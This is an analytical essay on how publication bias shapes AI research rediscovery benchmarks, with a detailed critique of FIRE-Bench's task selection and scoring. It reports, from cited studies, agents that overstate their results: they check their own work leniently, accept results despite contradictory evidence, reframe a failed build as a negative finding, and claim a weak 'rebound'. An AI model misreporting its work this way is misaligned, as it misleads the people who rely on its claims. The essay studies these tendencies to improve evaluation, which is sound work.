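# Publication bias in the choice of machine learning findings for AI rediscovery tests

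## How a published result becomes a test of AI research ability

A rediscovery task is a test in which an AI agent must reach a result that researchers have already published, with the method, the conclusion or both withheld. An agent here is a program built around a language model that can write code, run experiments and act on the results. Graders score the agent's answer against the published result, which is called the target. Machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, is a natural source of targets because most of its experiments run entirely on computers.

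Test builders use published results because new ones take a lot of work to check. If an agent claims that some training trick makes language models more accurate, an expert has to work out whether the experiment ran as described, whether the comparison was fair and whether the effect holds on other data. Even then, two experts may disagree. A published result already provides an answer to compare with the agent's. In FIRE-Bench, for instance, agents try to recover known findings about language models.

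Machine learning researchers have long tested models against hidden answers. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) describe the "common task framework", in which an organizer releases training data to everyone, keeps the true outcomes of a test set secret and scores the predictions that teams submit. The test set should come from the same source as the cases that matter later, so that a good score is evidence about those cases. Rediscovery tasks also hide the answers but lack this safeguard, because published findings are not a fair sample of the research that people attempt. Researchers are more likely to write up positive or striking work, reviewers to accept it and readers to notice it, a tendency called publication bias.

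A research direction is viable if competent work on it would produce a real result of the kind sought, and a dead end if no amount of skill would. The base rate is the share of attempted directions that are viable. It depends on who chooses them, so a lab that makes small changes to proven methods will have a higher base rate than one that tries riskier ideas. A rediscovery test estimates the success rate on proven targets, which is how often an agent succeeds when the direction is viable. It does not estimate the false success rate, which is how often the agent would claim success on a dead end, or the yield, which is the share of all attempted projects that end in a real result. A test could partly fill these gaps by including null targets, which are items built from directions that competent people tried and found not to work.

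### From idea to test item

Suppose a doctoral student suspects that a language model will learn faster if it reads short, simple texts first. Several things have to happen before that hunch becomes a benchmark question.

A student first has to choose one idea over others, and that choice already favors ideas that seem likely to work. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*, a paper calling on the field to publish negative results, that researchers who must publish regularly drift toward projects unlikely to have a negative outcome. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, describe a common way of running the experiments that follow, jokingly called "grad student descent", in which researchers start from a baseline, change things by trial and error, pursue any small gain, and construct an explanation once the result looks publishable. So a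 successful paper may rest on a dozen failed variants that it never mentions.

If no variant beats the existing methods, the student will probably drop the project. Karl and colleagues say that researchers may abandon such work quickly because it is unlikely to get published. Some people finish the experiments but never write the paper. The organizers of MLSys' *Journal of Opportunities, Unexpected limitations, Retrospectives, Negative results, and Experiences* say that negative results in their field are "often quietly shelved". Figures are available only from outside machine learning. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a 2014 study of social science experiments by Franco and colleagues, in which roughly two-thirds of the null results were never written up.

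The next stage is peer review, where it is hard to tell how much of the loss reviewers cause. Gencoglu and colleagues note that evidence from other fields suggests most of it occurs because authors don't submit their results, but that those authors may be anticipating what editors like. An accepted paper still has to attract attention, because people who build tests look for targets among papers they have heard of, often from prominent conferences.

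The test builder makes the final selection. An agent must be able to redo the work in a reasonable time on affordable hardware, and the conclusion must be clear enough to grade. A test could use the finding that starting with simple texts helps small models by a clear margin, but not the finding that it helped on two of five datasets for uncertain reasons. Published negative results tend to be hard to use. One of the two speakers in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), a dialogue about research on language processing, argues that negative results in that field are much harder to establish than positive ones. A method that failed may have failed because of a bug. Lee proposes sorting failures into flawed studies, sound studies that found nothing, and cases where nobody can tell which occurred. Only a sound study that found nothing would give the test a trustworthy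 negative result.

The filters between a research idea and a finished benchmark remove some directions that work along with most of those that don't. A student may give up a month too early on a sound idea, or a result may be real but too expensive to rerun. The finished benchmark doesn't show what share of the removed directions would have succeeded.

### What "positive" means

The phrase "positive result" covers three different things, and arguments about publication bias go wrong when they slide between them.

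In much of machine learning, a positive result means that a method beats its baseline, the existing method it competes with. Karl and colleagues define a positive result as one that rejects the null hypothesis, which is usually that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. In psychology and other experimental sciences, the phrase more often means that researchers predicted a difference between two conditions and found one. A machine learning experiment can be positive in this sense without improving anything. Nakkiran and Belkin (2022) complain in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning* that the top venues give little credit to experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application.

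A finding can also be positive in the looser sense that it is striking enough to publish. For example, people want to read a paper showing that language models fail at some simple task, even though it beats no baseline and need not establish any effect. Karl and colleagues distinguish new methods that fail to beat the state of the art from existing methods that turn out worse than everyone thought, and they judge that the field receives papers about existing methods more favorably. Their example is a 1994 paper by Bengio and colleagues that reported a failure and still became famous. It explained why recurrent neural networks, an older design for processing sequences, were so hard to train.

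A rediscovery target about model failure is a positive result, though it is easily mistaken for a null one. The researchers looked for an interesting weakness and found one, so an agent set to rediscover it is following a direction that leads to a finding. The corresponding null target would come from a team that suspected a weakness, tested for it properly and found that the models did not have it. Such papers are presumably rare.

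### How strong the filter is

The most detailed count of positive and negative results in machine learning covers one narrow area, solving equations from fluid mechanics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article that uses machine learning to solve these equations and compares its speed with that of a standard numerical solver. They found 82, of which 76 (93%) claimed to beat the standard solver, four claimed to lose to it, and two reported similar or mixed performance.

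They then checked whether the 76 winning comparisons were fair. They counted a comparison as fair if it tested the two solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time and used an efficient standard solver for the problem. Sixty of the 76 (79%) broke at least one of these rules. They also reran ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited articles, with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven. The most cited article in the review had reported a speed-up of up to a thousandfold, but the rerun found a speed-up of about sevenfold. In the next most cited, a solver reported as 24 times faster turned out to be ten times slower. Nine of the ten most cited articles had a weak baseline.

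Weak baselines create a separate problem from unpublished failures because they can make a rediscovery test's answer key wrong. An agent that correctly reported no speed-up over a strong baseline would then lose marks, while one that copied the field's weak baselines would gain them.

McGreivy and Hakim offer two further pieces of evidence that failures go unreported. They took a random sample of articles on machine learning for such equations and kept the 232 whose abstracts mention any positive or negative experimental result. Of these abstracts, 220 mention only positive results, 12 mention both kinds, and none mention only negative results. They also looked at 60 articles on the physics-informed neural network, a popular technique known to be far slower than standard solvers on these problems. Only seven of the 60 report the speed comparison anywhere, and five report it in the abstract.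 Of the 76 articles claiming a win, 61 report it in the abstract. This contrast is a little unfair, since an article had to compare speeds to be among the 76, but that does not explain why so few of the 60 mention the subject. McGreivy and Hakim call all this evidence of biased reporting but do not call it proof.

Medical prediction shows signs of the same filter. In published studies that use machine learning to detect brain disorders such as Alzheimer's disease, reported accuracy tends to fall as the number of patients rises, although more data should help a properly trained model or at worst make no difference. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, attribute this pattern to overfitting, where researchers tune a model until it fits the quirks of its test data, and to teams publishing only when accuracy exceeds some threshold.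 Small studies exceed it by luck more often because their estimates vary more. If this explanation is right, a target can be inflated even when the effect is real, and an agent that reruns the experiment honestly may get a result below the published number.

None of these figures compares the filtered literature with an unfiltered one. Psychology has something closer to that comparison because of registered reports, in which authors submit their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, reviewers judge the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. *Positive result rates in psychology*, a 2019 conference abstract by Scheel, compared 142 ordinary psychology papers with 68 registered reports by checking whether the first hypothesis in each was supported. It was supported in 95.77% of the ordinary papers and 42.65% of the registered reports. Lee reports that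 the 2021 journal version, by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, found support in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports.

If ordinary papers and registered reports test hypotheses of equal quality, 44 of every 100 hypotheses find support, and all 44 successes are published, then a literature that is 96% positive includes only about two of the 56 failures. The true loss is probably smaller, because flexible analysis turns some failures into successes and because the hypotheses are unlikely to be of equal quality. In the 2019 sample, nearly two-thirds of the registered reports were replications, while none of the ordinary papers were. Original registered reports found support 53.85% of the time and replications 35.71%, but the difference was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Scheel also warns that the registered reports and ordinary papers were sampled differently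 and that the comparison is observational.

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, think psychology and machine learning have a good deal in common, since both study complex systems with surprising behavior and both reward positive results. In machine learning, they suggest, hypothesizing after the fact can mean trying many ideas on a benchmark and publishing the most promising. But they also describe machine learning as fundamentally an applied discipline, and they note a dispute over whether fixing a plan in advance suits the development of computational methods at all. Positive results also mean different things in the two fields. The psychology figures count hypotheses that found support, while a typical machine learning paper claims a win over a baseline, and a researcher with spare computing time can keep adjusting a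 method until it wins. The psychology result is good evidence that a literature can look almost uniformly successful when something like half of the planned tests fail, but it would be a mistake to use 44% as a base rate for machine learning.

A workshop at NeurIPS, one of machine learning's main conferences, tried the registered-report model in 2020. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues announced a second round for 2021 in *The pre-registration workshop*, arguing that researchers often omit negative results and other groups then waste effort repeating them. The first round's proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many had positive results, and 23 papers from volunteers would give an unreliable estimate for the field anyway. Karl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that pre-registration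 had not caught on in machine learning. There are isolated cases, such as *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), which reports that a family of ideas for shrinking small language models did not work.

### A recent paper is still a selected success

The first concern about rediscovery tests is usually contamination, which occurs when the model saw the answer in training or can look it up during the test. Hofman and colleagues describe the more general problem of leakage, in which information from the test set gets into the training process and makes performance look better than it is. To prevent contamination, test builders pick papers that appeared after the model's training data ends and block the agent from searching for them.

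Using a recent paper does not remove selection bias. A paper published last month went through the same filters as one published ten years ago, so even an agent that has never seen it starts on a direction already shown to work. Using negative results, in turn, does not remove the problem of prior exposure. A null target taken from a well-known negative paper would give the agent a dead end, but a model trained on that paper would give up because it had already seen the result.

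Publication bias may also affect the agent in a way that no cut-off date can prevent. Lee argues that a language model trained mostly on reports of success will overestimate the chance that an experiment works, even one it has never read about. This is still a conjecture. To test it, Lee proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, hiding the outcomes and asking for the probability of success. Lee predicts that models will give the failed trials too high a probability of success.

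## What a success rate on proven targets leaves out

Suppose an agent passes half of a rediscovery test without having seen the answers. In real research it would probably succeed less often, because some of the directions it tried would be dead ends. The size of the drop depends on how common dead ends are.

Let π be the base rate of viable directions, s the success rate on proven targets, and f the false success rate, which is the share of dead ends on which the agent claims success. The agent gets a real result only when the direction is viable and it succeeds, so its yield is πs. Dead ends make up 1 − π of projects, so the agent claims success on πs + (1 − π)f of them in total. The share of those claims that are true is πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

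Suppose an agent takes on 1,000 projects with π = 0.1, s = 0.5 and f = 0.3. It succeeds on 50 of the 100 viable directions, a yield of 5% across all projects. It also claims success on 270 of the 900 dead ends. In total it claims success on 320 projects, or 32%, and about 16% of those claims are true. The agent would score 50% on a rediscovery test, ten times its yield. That ratio is s/(πs) = 1/π, so it doesn't depend on s.

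### The same arithmetic in medicine

The formula for the share of true claims comes from the debate over unreliable medical research, where Ioannidis (2005) used it in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. There, s is a study's statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect that exists, and f is the false-positive rate, which researchers usually set at 5%. In *The Certainty Bound*, Pollanen (2026) restates the formula in odds. The odds that a claim is true equal the odds that the hypothesis was true to begin with, multiplied by s/f. For the invented agent, s/f is only 1.67, so a claim of success raises the probability that the direction is viable from 10% to 16%. For half of its claims to be true, f would have to fall to about 5.6%.

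Ordinary habits can produce an f of 0.3. Pollanen models a researcher who tries one legitimate analysis after another and reports the first that succeeds. If each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive and the analyses are independent, seven tries bring f to 30%. An agent can quickly run seven variants of an experiment that needs little compute. Agents also seem to check their own work too leniently. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, includes a manual review of 64 submissions from nine agents. The reviewers found that some agents treated limited checks as evidence that they had met broader requirements, or accepted results despite contradictory evidence. This is a reason to expect a high f, but it doesn't show how high, and tests on null targets could measure that.

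Critics have disputed Ioannidis's conclusion more than his algebra. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect. They object that his proof is partly circular, because his model limits how much evidence any study can provide. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) accepts that most findings in exploratory research may be false but denies that this shows bad practice, since a low π can produce it even when researchers design and run their studies well. Both points apply to agents. The formula's output is only as accurate as the values of π, s and f put into it, and a low share of true claims does not by itself mean that an agent works badly.

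The model also simplifies by treating every hypothesis as either true or false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains. A training trick in machine learning may improve accuracy by three points or by 0.05 points, and whether the direction counts as viable depends on the threshold chosen. A stricter threshold lowers π, so any figure for π needs to be reported with the threshold used.

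### What a dead end costs

The yield is the number of successes per project, but a lab paying for the computing time would care more about the cost per success. If every project costs one unit, the invented agent spends 1/s = 2 units per success on proven targets and 1/(πs) = 20 units in the field. Pollanen does the same calculation for two areas of science. Psychology before its recent reforms needed about 29 studies per genuine discovery, assuming a base rate of 10% and power of 35%. Research on candidate genes, which tests whether particular genes influence a trait, needed about 100, assuming a base rate of 2%.

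Few researchers pursue a bad idea to the end, though. If an agent drops each dead end after spending a fraction c of the full cost, its cost per success is (π + (1 − π)c) divided by πs. With c = 0.2, this is 5.6 units. Dropping dead ends early therefore shrinks the gap in cost per success between test and field from tenfold to 2.8-fold, even though the agent is no better at carrying out viable projects.

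That figure assumes that the agent spots every dead end at the same early point and never gives up on a direction that would have worked. The table relaxes these assumptions, still with invented numbers.

| What the agent does (π = 0.1, s = 0.5) | Units spent per real result |
|---|---|
| Works only on proven targets | 2 |
| Works on the real mix and finishes every project | 20 |
| Drops every dead end at a fifth of the cost | 5.6 |
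| Drops 70% of dead ends at a fifth of the cost, finishes the rest and claims success on them | 9.9 |
| Drops every dead end at a fifth of the cost, and half of the viable directions too | 9.6 |

The 9.9 units don't include the work of checking claims. With f at 0.3, someone has to check an average of 6.4 claims to find each true one. The agent that also drops half the viable directions uses a similar amount per result but finds only half as many.

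How much a rediscovery score is inflated depends heavily on how well an agent decides when to stop. Proven targets cannot test that decision, because none of them calls for abandoning the main question. Some evidence exists outside such tests, mostly from close reading of a few runs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) followed two agents that reran experiments and added checks when criticized. Neither agent ever abandoned an approach and started over, although their own automated reviews kept coming back negative. One agent failed to build the detector it had planned, argued that no such detector could exist, and wrote that up as a negative result, perhaps because its instructions required a paper and gave it no option to abstain.

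*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes other agents that stop too soon, settling on the first defensible explanation and writing their report after one shallow pass. An outside control loop made them keep searching. In one run, the loop blocked an agent from stopping at a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline. In another, it forced a further round of search, after which the agent still kept the baseline as its answer.

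An agent can both finish too early and fail to restart if it responds to an obstacle by writing up whatever it has. The reviewers in *Into the Unknown* describe something close to this: agents recognize an unmet requirement, then document the shortfall without trying to fix it. In the table's terms, such an agent would save little on dead ends and also lose some viable directions. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) leaves the decision to people, on the grounds that interpreting a negative result takes knowledge of the field.

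### Knowing that there is an answer

In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared science to codebreaking. He wrote that the most useful thing a codebreaker can know is that the message is not gibberish. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" to it, so Wiener thought the only secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping had been that one could be built. The 50% is a figure of speech, but the effect is easy to work out for the invented agent.

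Suppose the agent runs an experiment and finds nothing. On a proven target, the direction is certain to be viable, so the agent must have made a mistake or picked the wrong setup, and it should look for the bug. In the field, a null result can come from a viable direction that the agent mishandled (5% of all projects) or from a dead end that it correctly identified (63%). The null result therefore lowers the chance that the direction is viable from 10% to about 7%. An independent second attempt succeeds half the time on the proven target but less than 4% of the time in the field, where it is over seven times as likely to produce a false claim as a real result. Second attempts are rarely independent because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes, which lowers the value of trying again in both settings.

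Persistence therefore looks better on a rediscovery test than it would elsewhere. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides an example. Its system, Station, lets six agents choose their own lines of work, run experiments and read each other's write-ups. Du and Chung gave Station the research questions of three papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had selected for talks. They withheld the results and split each paper's findings into ten to twelve items. They also added two mechanisms to keep the agents from drifting toward easier questions. A supervising agent makes the others keep to their proposed direction for a fixed period, and lets them switch only in exceptional cases, such as a missing software package. The system also periodically prompts each agent to reassess its work as a human researcher in the field would.

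On a task about whether a game-playing program forms internal plans, Station recovered 75.8% of the items with both mechanisms and 57.9% without them. The average project also ran longer with them, at 67.0 time steps against 55.5. Each figure comes from three runs, and Du and Chung removed the two mechanisms together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rule against switching. Some of the agents' lines of work must have led nowhere even on this task. But the question as a whole had an answer worth a conference talk. On a question without such an answer, a rule against switching would keep agents on every dead end for longer.

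An agent can benefit from a proven target without being told that an answer exists. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents one task as a question about how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in its input. The wording suggests that position matters. The agent also receives the scope of the original experiment, such as its datasets, and the measures used to judge it, so it starts with a setup in which the effect is known to appear. Even an agent that took no hint from these details would benefit, because however long it persisted, it would be working on a viable question.

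A rediscovery test may also miss an agent's tendency to give up on ideas too early. *Agon* (2026), an account of a large automated research system, reports that the system tends to drop an idea after one negative experiment, where an experienced researcher would suspect a subtle bug. An agent that assumes there is something to find has less reason to do this.

### When selection lowers a score

Selection can also make a test harder than ordinary research. Reviewers like surprises, so predictable results are less likely to reach a top conference. If an agent succeeds on 50% of published targets but would succeed on 70% of ordinary viable directions, and 10% of directions are viable (π = 0.1), its yield is 7%. Using the success rate on published targets would give an estimate of only 5%.

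Graders also score against one team's account of what mattered. In a task about how recurrent neural networks store information over time, Station's agents put much of their effort into improving memory performance under limited capacity. Du and Chung consider that direction scientifically valuable, but the target paper explained how the networks represent and forget information, and the agents recovered only 41.9% of its findings. Wang and colleagues count any claim that the source paper doesn't support as a false positive. They separately track valid work that took a different route and report that it is rare.

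Wrong targets do more damage, because an agent loses points for correctly finding no effect. Suppose a share w of targets are false positives, and an agent succeeds on a share s of the true targets and makes a false claim on a share f of the wrong ones. If every false claim matches the published one, the measured score is (1 − w)s + wf. With w = 0.2, an agent with s = 0.5 and f = 0.3 scores 46%. An equally skilled agent that never makes a false claim scores 40%, so the test ranks the more reliable agent lower.

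Nobody has a good figure for w in machine learning. Wang and colleagues rely on peer review at top conferences for confidence in their targets. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites replication projects in which about 36% of 100 psychology studies and 11 of 53 landmark cancer studies replicated, but experiments in those fields are noisier than most in machine learning. The weak baselines that McGreivy and Hakim found show that machine learning findings can be wrong for other reasons. Popularity may also matter, since Ioannidis argues that findings are less reliable in crowded fields, because if enough teams test a false idea, one of them will get a positive result by chance. At a base rate of 10%, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result from a single team is true 64% of the time. If ten teams test each idea and readers hear only that at least one succeeded, the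 figure is 22%. Test builders who look for targets in busy research areas take on some of this risk.

The exaggeration that Saidi and colleagues suspect in small medical studies is known in statistics as the winner's curse, and it affects true findings too. If a method improves accuracy by one point, measurement noise has a standard deviation of one point, and teams publish only when they measure a gain above two points, the published gains will average about 2.5 points. An agent that repeats the experiment competently has only a 16% chance of measuring a gain above two points. Pollanen notes that the winner's curse also undermines replication studies in psychology, where teams that choose their sample size to detect the published effect have less statistical power than they think. The problem is smaller when the agent has to find only the direction of an effect or the shape of a curve, rather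 than a number.

The base rate π limits how much these effects can offset the missing dead ends. Since s cannot exceed 1, the yield cannot exceed π, so a score above π overstates the yield, however difficult or faulty the targets are. A score of 50%, for example, could understate the yield only if more than half of the directions the agent would otherwise work on were viable. That might be true in areas where researchers make small changes to proven methods.

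### Whose base rate?

Multiplying by a base rate from human research is a mistake, because that rate depends on how people chose which hypotheses to test. Pollanen warns against one version of this mistake, noting that π is the share of true hypotheses among those selected for testing, not among all conceivable hypotheses. His illustrative values run from about 30% for clinical trials that build on earlier-phase evidence to one in 100,000 for scans of the whole genome. Ioannidis likewise ties the figure to whether a field pursues likely relationships or searches for a few true ones among thousands. A human lab's π reflects its preliminary data, its hunches and the advice of colleagues who tried something similar, even when it is measured carefully from records that count every attempt.

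Agents that pick their own directions choose differently from researchers. Du and Chung asked an author of the paper on internal planning to rate 24 proposals from Station's agents that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. One person's ratings of proposals on one topic are weak evidence, and an author may undervalue approaches unlike their own. The ratings also measure interest, and a dull proposal can still produce a true result. But if "a result of the kind sought" means one that the field would care about, the ratings suggest a low π for these agents.

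An agent's base rate of ideas that work could also be higher than a human's. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* observes that agents tend toward conventional suggestions, and conventional ideas often work, if only slightly. Easier experiments tend to lower the base rate, because people who can try a thousand ideas with the effort that ten used to take will also try worse ones.

Published papers can't settle the comparison either. Dahl (2026) makes this point about a study in which language models' research ideas bridged two existing areas much more often than published human papers did. Dahl argues that such ideas are easy to think of and easy to reject, so human researchers may have just as many but drop them before publication. He suggests asking people for their first ideas from the same starting material, or sampling rejected submissions, abandoned drafts and unfunded proposals. Until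 someone does this, we will know almost as little about the ideas humans choose from as about those the agents choose from.

### What a score can still support

A success rate on proven targets is more reliable for comparing agents than for forecasting their yields. If two agents get their directions from the same source, the same π multiplies both yields, so the agent with the higher s has the higher yield. This also requires that the proven targets resemble the viable directions the agents will meet later, that few targets are wrong, and that the score behaves like a success rate. Many tests give partial credit, and an agent that recovers half of the findings in every paper may never recover all the findings in any paper.

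An agent with a lower yield can be more useful. A second invented agent, with s = 0.4 and f = 0.05, ranks below the first on the test and has a lower yield (4% compared with 5%). But 47% of its claims are true, compared with 16% of the first agent's, so a lab that has to check every claim would probably prefer it.

The ranking is most reliable as a measure of execution, meaning how well an agent carries out a direction that someone else has good reason to trust. Station recovered an average of 62.7% of the findings across the three tasks, compared with 15.4% for Codex Multiagent-v2, an OpenAI system in which a lead agent delegates to others. Both systems had the same questions and matched experiment time. A researcher who already has a promising question can reasonably count this result in Station's favor. The comparison is less useful to someone who also wants agents to choose the questions,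 because some of Station's lead may come from rules that discourage giving up.

Low scores are informative too. An agent that rarely succeeds when every direction is viable is unlikely to succeed often when most are not, unless the target findings are wrong or unusually hard to rediscover.

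## FIRE-Bench: recovering findings about language models

FIRE-Bench tests whether AI agents can recover published findings about language models. Wang and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. An agent receives a research question, datasets and access to the language models it will study. It designs and runs its own experiments, and an automated grader compares its conclusions with those of the original paper. Every task comes from a paper that reported a finding, so the scores measure very little beyond performance on questions already known to yield one.

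### From a paper to a question

To build a task, Wang and colleagues first have a language model break the paper into a tree. The root is the paper's broadest question, narrower questions branch off it, and each leaf is a single experiment with its dataset, method, measure and published result. People checked five of these trees for accuracy and gave them average ratings between 4.8 and 5 out of 5.

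Wang and colleagues then pick a leaf that matches one of the paper's main figures or tables. The leaf's result becomes the target, and the question one level up becomes the agent's task. The agent also gets the leaf's datasets and measure, but not the original design or the conclusion. If it received the whole leaf, it would only have to carry out an experiment someone else designed, as in replication benchmarks.

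One task comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues. They gave language models a question and a set of documents, and varied the position of the document that contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. The agent has to find out how accuracy depends on position, which presupposes that it does.

The tree for this paper, which Wang and colleagues show on their project website, has a more neutral root question, which is whether models use information equally well anywhere in a long text or whether position matters. An agent working from that question would have to consider that position might make no difference, whereas the narrower question already contains part of the answer.

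Not every task reveals this much about its answer. Of the 30 questions in the core set, 18 open in a yes-or-no form, although the answers to some of these are still easy to guess. One is whether the order of premises affects a model's reasoning even when the logic stays the same, and few people would write a paper reporting no effect. The most revealing question concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Its wording includes the suspected mechanism and describes the effects as both beneficial and harmful.

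### Choosing the papers

Wang and colleagues describe a search of the 2024 and 2025 proceedings of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for terms such as "LLM" and "language model". A small language model then classified the results. It kept papers that mainly analyze how language models behave and dropped those that mainly offer a new architecture, training algorithm, benchmark or theory. About 50 papers remained. Two of the authors read them and kept 30 that met three criteria:

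- The experiments use only public data and models.
- The core experiments run within 24 hours on modest hardware, without large-scale training.
- The paper reports specific, non-trivial findings backed by a figure or table.

Suppose another team had repeated the *Lost in the Middle* experiment on newer models and found that position made no difference. Their paper would pass the keyword search and the classifier, since neither depends on the result, and it could easily meet the first two criteria. But it might fail the third, because a reader could well call a flat line trivial, even though it is as specific and checkable as a U-shape.

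A null result would more likely have been excluded before the search began, because researchers first had to write it up and get it into one of three selective conferences. The manual review removed only about 20 papers, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many failed each criterion. Even if all 20 were null results, the conferences and the researchers who ran the studies may well have filtered out far more.

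Selection also happens inside each paper. The tree for *Lost in the Middle* contains null results. In a simpler test, which required looking up an entry in a long list, the Claude models performed perfectly wherever the entry was. In another branch, instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow requests) did not fix the weakness in the middle. Either result could have become a null target backed by a published experiment, but the rule of choosing a main figure or table excludes both.

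The final list doesn't fully match the procedure. Five of the 30 papers come from outside the three conferences, including *Lost in the Middle*, which appeared in a computational linguistics journal. Three of the five are listed as preprints or a conference submission, so they may not have had the peer review that Wang and colleagues rely on for confidence in their targets. Two more papers come from a NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, although the classifier was supposed to exclude new benchmarks. Wang and colleagues don't explain these additions. If they added papers they already knew, a paper's fame also affected whether it was selected.

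### Scoring an answer

A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the paper's text about the target figure into single claims, then identifies which of the agent's claims the paper supports. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall (R) is the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered. The main score, F1, is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either P or R is low.

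Suppose the text of *Lost in the Middle* yields three claims: accuracy is high when the relevant document comes first, high when it comes last, and lowest in between. If an agent makes four claims, and two of them match two of the paper's claims, its precision is 50%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 57%.

One run of this task, printed in the appendix, shows how hard the full answer is to recover. The agent tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on stacks of 20 documents, with 200 questions at each position. Accuracy was 53.4% when the relevant document was among the first five, 42.7% around the middle and 45.1% among the last five. The drop from the beginning to the middle was statistically clear, but the rise at the end was not, even with 4,000 prompts, so the experiment established only half of the U-shaped pattern. The agent still reported a "mild rebound", which it called a possible effect. Wang and colleagues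 print another answer that described only a decline, and they class it as a failure of analysis because the agent overlooked a slight recovery at the end. If that recovery was as weak as in the first run, the agent was marked down for being cautious.

The grader also adds some noise. Wang and colleagues compared it with human judgment and found a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86, but they describe this in their appendix as a check on how it splits text into claims. They don't give a separate figure for how well it matches claims to the paper. In one of their examples, advice to put key content first counts as equivalent to a claim about the rebound at the end.

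### The results and their age

Wang and colleagues ran most of the experiments in August 2025, with three runs per agent on each task. In the table, an unmatched claim is one the paper doesn't support.

| Agent and model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unmatched claims that contradict the paper | Unmatched claims that are plausible alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 65.5% | 10.9% |
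| Codex, GPT-5 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 | 70.9% | 10.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 | 66.7% | 5.0% |
| OpenHands, o4-mini | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 | 42.0% | 4.5% |

Scores varied widely between runs of the same agent on the same task, which the averages don't show. On a task about how well models can tell that they are being tested, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one zero would produce. A user who ran the agent only once could not have known whether that run was perfect or a zero.

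Agents did worse on ten further tasks about image models and the internal workings of neural networks. Wang and colleagues write that all three agents they tested on these tasks averaged below 25, but their table lists an average of 30.2 for Codex, and the individual task scores support that figure. OpenHands averaged 23.4 with o4-mini and 13.3 with GPT-5. Wang and colleagues left out Claude Code because of its cost.

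These results are more than a year old, and the leaderboard on the project website lists only the same four agents. Later tests of rediscovery include newer models but use different tasks and scoring. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) covers ten scientific fields, and its best agent, Claude Code, averages 21.5 on the benchmark's own scale. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) includes 40 research problems that people have since solved. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved none of them and GPT-6.1-sol solved two when they had no web access and could stop at any time. Both usually stopped within minutes, although they had three hours. When the evaluators made them continue, they solved four and seven, respectively. As with Station's rule against switching direction, persistence helps here because every problem has a known solution.

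Neither test shows how current agents would do on FIRE-Bench. The score of 46.7 is best read as a record of what agents could do in mid-2025.

### What the cutoff comparison tests

An agent might do well on FIRE-Bench because its model was trained on the source papers. To check for this, Wang and colleagues compared results on tasks from papers published before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, which they put at June 2024 for o4-mini and September 2024 for GPT-5. They also sorted tasks by difficulty so that they would not mistake the effect of easier tasks in older papers for memorization.

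The results are mixed. On medium tasks, OpenHands with GPT-5 averaged 44.5 before the cutoff and 23.1 after it, which is the pattern contamination would produce. On hard tasks, its average rose from 22.6 before the cutoff to 31.0 after it. Each group contains one to eight tasks, and the comparison covers only the two OpenHands agents. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that they found no strong sign of contamination but have not ruled it out.

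The comparison can't detect selection bias, because the papers on both sides of the cutoff passed through the same filters. If selection raised every score by 20 points, the difference between the two groups would not change.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the format protects against memorization, because even an agent that remembers the paper has to write working code and draw its conclusions from the output. They inspected the logs and found no agent looking up the source paper. This protection is weaker when the output is ambiguous. *Lost in the Middle* circulated as a preprint in 2023, well before either cutoff, so an agent may remember the U-shape, which would give it a reason to read a rise of 2.4 points as a rebound.

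### When the agent and the paper disagree

Depending on the agent, between 42% and 71% of unmatched claims contradict the paper. Given the precision figures, that is roughly 27% to 39% of all the agents' claims. In these cases, the agent may have made a mistake, the paper may be wrong, or the finding may not hold for the models and budget that the agent had. To tell these apart, someone would have to rerun the source experiments under the agent's conditions. Wang and colleagues report no such reruns.

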